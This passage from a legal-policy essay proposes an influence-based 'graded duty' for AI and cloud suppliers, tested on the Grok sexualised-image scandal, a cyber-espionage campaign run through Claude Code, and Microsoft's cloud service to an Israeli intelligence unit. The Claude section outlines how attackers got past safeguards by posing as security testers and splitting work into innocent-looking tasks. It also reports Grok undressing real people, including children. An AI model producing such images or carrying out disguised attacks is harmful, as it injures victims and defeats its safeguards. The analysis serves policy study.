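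The proposed rule takes three principles from the 2007 judgment, which are that the duty begins with knowledge, that the effort required depends on influence, and that no one is excused on the ground that others would have failed. But the Court condemned only a manifest failure, and only after genocide had taken place, and it awarded no money. Under the proposed rule, a regulator could act on a smaller failure and before any harm. The rule's approach to damages comes from the Dutch ruling that made the State pay for a lost 10 per cent chance of survival.

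For example, a fraudster takes $100,000 from a pensioner after two cloud hosts each failed to check the fraudster's identity. One check alone would have achieved nothing, because the fraudster could have gone to the other host, so a court that considered each host separately would award nothing. Both checks together would have had a 60 per cent chance of stopping the fraud, so under the graded duty the hosts would pay the pensioner $60,000 between them.

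### Earlier uses of the Court's test

A brief search in December 2026 found no scholar who had used the Court's test to set the duties of AI companies or other technology suppliers. The nearest work is Pietropaoli's *Obligations of Third States and Corporations to Prevent and Punish Genocide* (2024), a legal opinion on Gaza for the campaign groups Al-Haq Europe and SOMO. Pietropaoli applies the test to States, and argues that those that have strong political ties to Israel and give it money and weapons have a greater duty to act. For companies, Pietropaoli relies instead on complicity and the UN Guiding Principles.

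Pietropaoli argues that a company that knows of a genocide and does not distance itself risks complicity just by doing business and paying taxes in Israel. The Court's idea of complicity was much narrower, since it required aid to the perpetrators and knowledge of their plans. A duty to prevent would suit such a company better than complicity, and would probably require little of it, because an ordinary taxpayer has little influence over an army.

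Other writers also place the main duty on States. APC, a network of digital rights groups, adds only that social media companies "should certainly take note" of the duty to prevent genocide. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that States must protect people's lives from dangerous AI, whether public bodies or private companies design it. On that view, a company's duty must come from national legislation, as it would under the six-part rule.

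### Sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Grok had its own account on X, so users could make and share images in the same place. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that people wore "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, Computer Weekly reported. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

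X was a subsidiary of xAI, according to PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*, so one corporate group had nearly all the influence over the outcome. It trained the model, chose its safeguards, received the requests, and could delete posts and close accounts.

The group had reason to expect trouble before December. Three US senators cited research that the Grok app had made more than 70 sexualised images of children since August (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last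 quarter.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. PBS reported that journalists who asked about the images at first got only the reply "legacy media lies". By 15 January, X had announced that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that only paying subscribers could make images with it. TechSpot cited reports that the block was easy to bypass. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). xAI says it strictly prohibits users from undressing real people with its tools.

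On the reported facts, xAI and X would probably have breached the graded duty. They announced a block within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, so they could very likely have built one before launching the feature. Because they belonged to one group, neither could claim to have left the problem to the other. But the figure for the size of the safety team comes from press reports about internal documents, and Ofcom has not reached a finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to illegal content in October and said it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

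Apple also had some influence because it decides which apps iPhone owners can get from its App Store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent to the three senators on 30 January. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its rules, and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update as inadequate. After the next round, it was satisfied with X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It eventually approved a later version of Grok.

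Apple probably met its duty once it began to act. It started with a private warning rather than a removal, which spared lawful users, and the developer made changes. However, the published accounts do not date each rejection, and a deadline of days would have been reasonable for harm this grave. Apple's general checks look weaker. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) cites a January investigation that found Apple and Google had hosted dozens of apps for making fake nudes, and a store can easily find an app that advertises this purpose.

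Britain's Online Safety Act assigns duties by a service's formal role. It broadly covers services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Act generally did not cover a private exchange with a chatbot. Oddly, the regulator's powers over the same picture, made by the same company's model, depended on where the user had asked for it. A duty based on influence would cover both cases, since xAI controlled the model in each.

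Lawmakers can close such gaps, but the European ban on these systems took effect only about eleven months after the images spread. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act, and argues that X should have included Grok in its risk reports all along. If that is right, weak enforcement explains at least part of the European failure, and a graded duty enforced just as weakly might have done no better.

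### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in mid-September 2025, in which hackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, whose own conduct is in question. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but it names no victims and publishes no evidence for the attribution that an outsider could check.

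The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

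Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing earlier warning systems. A company with this much influence owes a strong response, and Anthropic's response probably met that duty. Some of the break-ins succeeded, but that does not breach an obligation of conduct.

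The period before detection is harder to judge. In June 2025 Anthropic had already found hackers using Claude in break-ins, though people directed that work more closely than in the later campaign. So by September it knew of a serious risk, and it could have foreseen that criminals would pose as security testers. At its peak the campaign sent several requests a second, faster than any person could type, but honest customers also run automated software at that speed. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

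Anthropic's report does not say when the campaign began. If Anthropic noticed it after two days, its monitoring worked well, but if it took two months, a regulator would want to know why. The regulator would have to compare Anthropic with a careful developer in September 2025, before identity checks for security work became more common.

The rule would not allow Anthropic to defend a slow response by saying that the hackers would have used another company's model. That claim might be true, since Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how other advanced models behave.

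The graded duty could also apply to companies that Anthropic's report leaves out. The hackers ran their tools on dedicated machines and mostly used standard security software that anybody can download. If they rented the machines, the host might have noticed the traffic or received complaints from the targets. Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, so we can't tell from its report whether any host had any warning, though the chip maker almost certainly had none.

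A fault rule would require much the same inquiry into how careful Anthropic was. European rules for the most capable models also require developers to address the risk of cyberattacks. For the developer, the graded duty therefore adds little beyond allowing a regulator to act before a break-in succeeds. A developer would also be in a worse position than Anthropic under the graded duty if it had monitored too little to notice the campaign.

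### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian article, it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

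Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had never opened the customer's files. It had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

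According to The New Arab, the review found that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith said only that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Storage records can show how much data a customer keeps and where, but not whose phone calls the data contains.

Much of the data was probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

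The graded duty would have required Microsoft to start asking questions no later than August, and arguably in February. The evidence it found was in its own business records, so an earlier review would not have invaded anyone's privacy. But a defence ministry storing a lot of data is not suspicious in itself, and Microsoft may not have known what to look for until the Guardian's sources spoke. Nobody can say with confidence whether Microsoft breached the duty without knowing what it checked in response to the February report.

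The rule also does not settle whether Microsoft should have suspended the service in August, while it was still investigating. An immediate suspension might have prevented the data from being moved, but it might also have cut off lawful work, and Microsoft would have been acting against a government based on claims from anonymous sources. Temporarily blocking transfers of the disputed data would have been milder, if the contract and local law allowed it.

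If the unit did move to Amazon, the duty would have passed to Amazon. Amazon had access to the same press reports, and Microsoft's withdrawal was a further warning. The digital rights group EFF reported that neither Google nor Amazon had given a substantive answer to its questions about their human rights commitments, but that is not evidence that Amazon accepted the data. Under the proposed rule, neither Microsoft nor Amazon could have justified serving the unit on the grounds that the other had done so or would do so.

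The case also shows that a company can have influence over a customer without knowing whether the customer is doing wrong. Espionage against companies and sexual images of children are crimes almost everywhere, whereas a government may defend surveillance as necessary for security. Microsoft applied its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith described the decision as one about which products to offer, and reminded employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country". Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an important first step. A legislature would have to define which kinds of surveillance count as misuse before it could turn such a choice into a duty.

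### How the three approaches compare

| Company | Fault | Formal role | Graded duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and X | Probably liable if poor safeguards caused harm | British law covers image sharing on X, but not image creation in the separate Grok app | Probably in breach in both places |
| Apple | Hard to show, since it did not make the images | Outside the main categories of the British Act | Had to act on complaints, and probably did. Its general checks look weak |
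| Anthropic | Depends on how long it missed the campaign | Has European duties for the most capable models | Probably met after detection, unclear before |
| Microsoft | Hard to show from what it knew | No general duty to prevent this kind of misuse | Had to investigate by August at the latest. Unclear whether it should have done so sooner |

The approaches agree most when one company has most of the influence and ignores obvious danger. They differ most over Apple and Microsoft, which supplied something useful but neither built the harmful product nor told anybody to misuse it. A lawmaker concerned mainly with companies like xAI could therefore rely on a good fault rule with fewer gaps between roles. The case for a graded duty is stronger for suppliers such as Apple and Microsoft.

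The duty is also least precise for those suppliers. If removing an app from a store would prevent 5 per cent of the misuse, the store clearly has to answer complaints but doesn't need as many safety staff as the developer. It is much less clear whether the store must test every update, or how many days it should give the developer to fix a fault. Comparing the cost of each step with its marginal effect would help, but nobody has published the figures for any of the three cases.

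A simple solution would be to require minor actors to respond to specific warnings and check what a product openly claims to do, but not to search for hidden misuse. Apple would then have to reject an app sold for undressing people in images, but could wait for complaints before acting on a general chatbot. Some misuse would continue until somebody complained, but requiring every supplier to search for hidden misuse would greatly reduce privacy and lead to many mistakes.

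British law leaves minor actors with even less to decide. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. These companies don't have to estimate their own influence, because the court tells them what to do, but they may do nothing until the order arrives. In *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee that a court-led process does not allow particularly fast action, and suggested a new power for Ofcom to require urgent interim steps from the platforms it regulates.

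### Who would judge a company's influence

Each company would have to make the first assessment, since it knows its own systems, but X's risk reports show why a company's own assessment is not enough. A regulator would need the power to demand records, test the safeguards and correct the assessment, and the company would need a right to appeal to a court. Ofcom can already compel a company to provide information, and must let the company respond to provisional findings before it makes a final decision.

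Investigating a company fairly takes time. Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026 and had not issued provisional findings by 14 October. A regulator that also had to measure the influence of an app store, a cloud host and a payment company might take even longer. It could save time by first investigating the company with the most obvious influence, while ordering the others to take simple interim steps.

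The more serious objection is that the duty lacks legal certainty. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it faces a penalty, especially when fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, as under the Online Safety Act. A court that assesses a company's influence once the harm is known may expect steps that looked unnecessary at the time. Managers who fear this may refuse lawful customers or monitor everybody.

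Companies already face some uncertainty of this kind. The Online Safety Act requires "proportionate measures" against illegal content without specifying how many moderators a company must employ. The uncertainty also varied across the three cases. xAI could tell without a formula that it should stop its chatbot from undressing children in images, but Microsoft and Apple faced much harder questions about when to act and how far to go.

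A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the minimum duty as a fixed list, with worked examples for each role and kind of misuse. A company that followed the guidance for its role would normally not be fined, unless it knew of a danger that the guidance did not cover. Such guidance goes out of date quickly. A list written in early 2025 might have barely covered hackers who let a model do most of the work, and some companies would have done only what the list required.

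The penalties could also depend on how clear the duty was. The regulator would immediately fine a company that failed to meet the published minimum or ignored grave harm it could easily stop. In doubtful cases, it would first order specific steps and fine the company only if it refused. Apple would therefore not risk a large penalty for giving a developer a week too long. But some companies would escape punishment for a first bad judgment, and their victims might have to rely on compensation.
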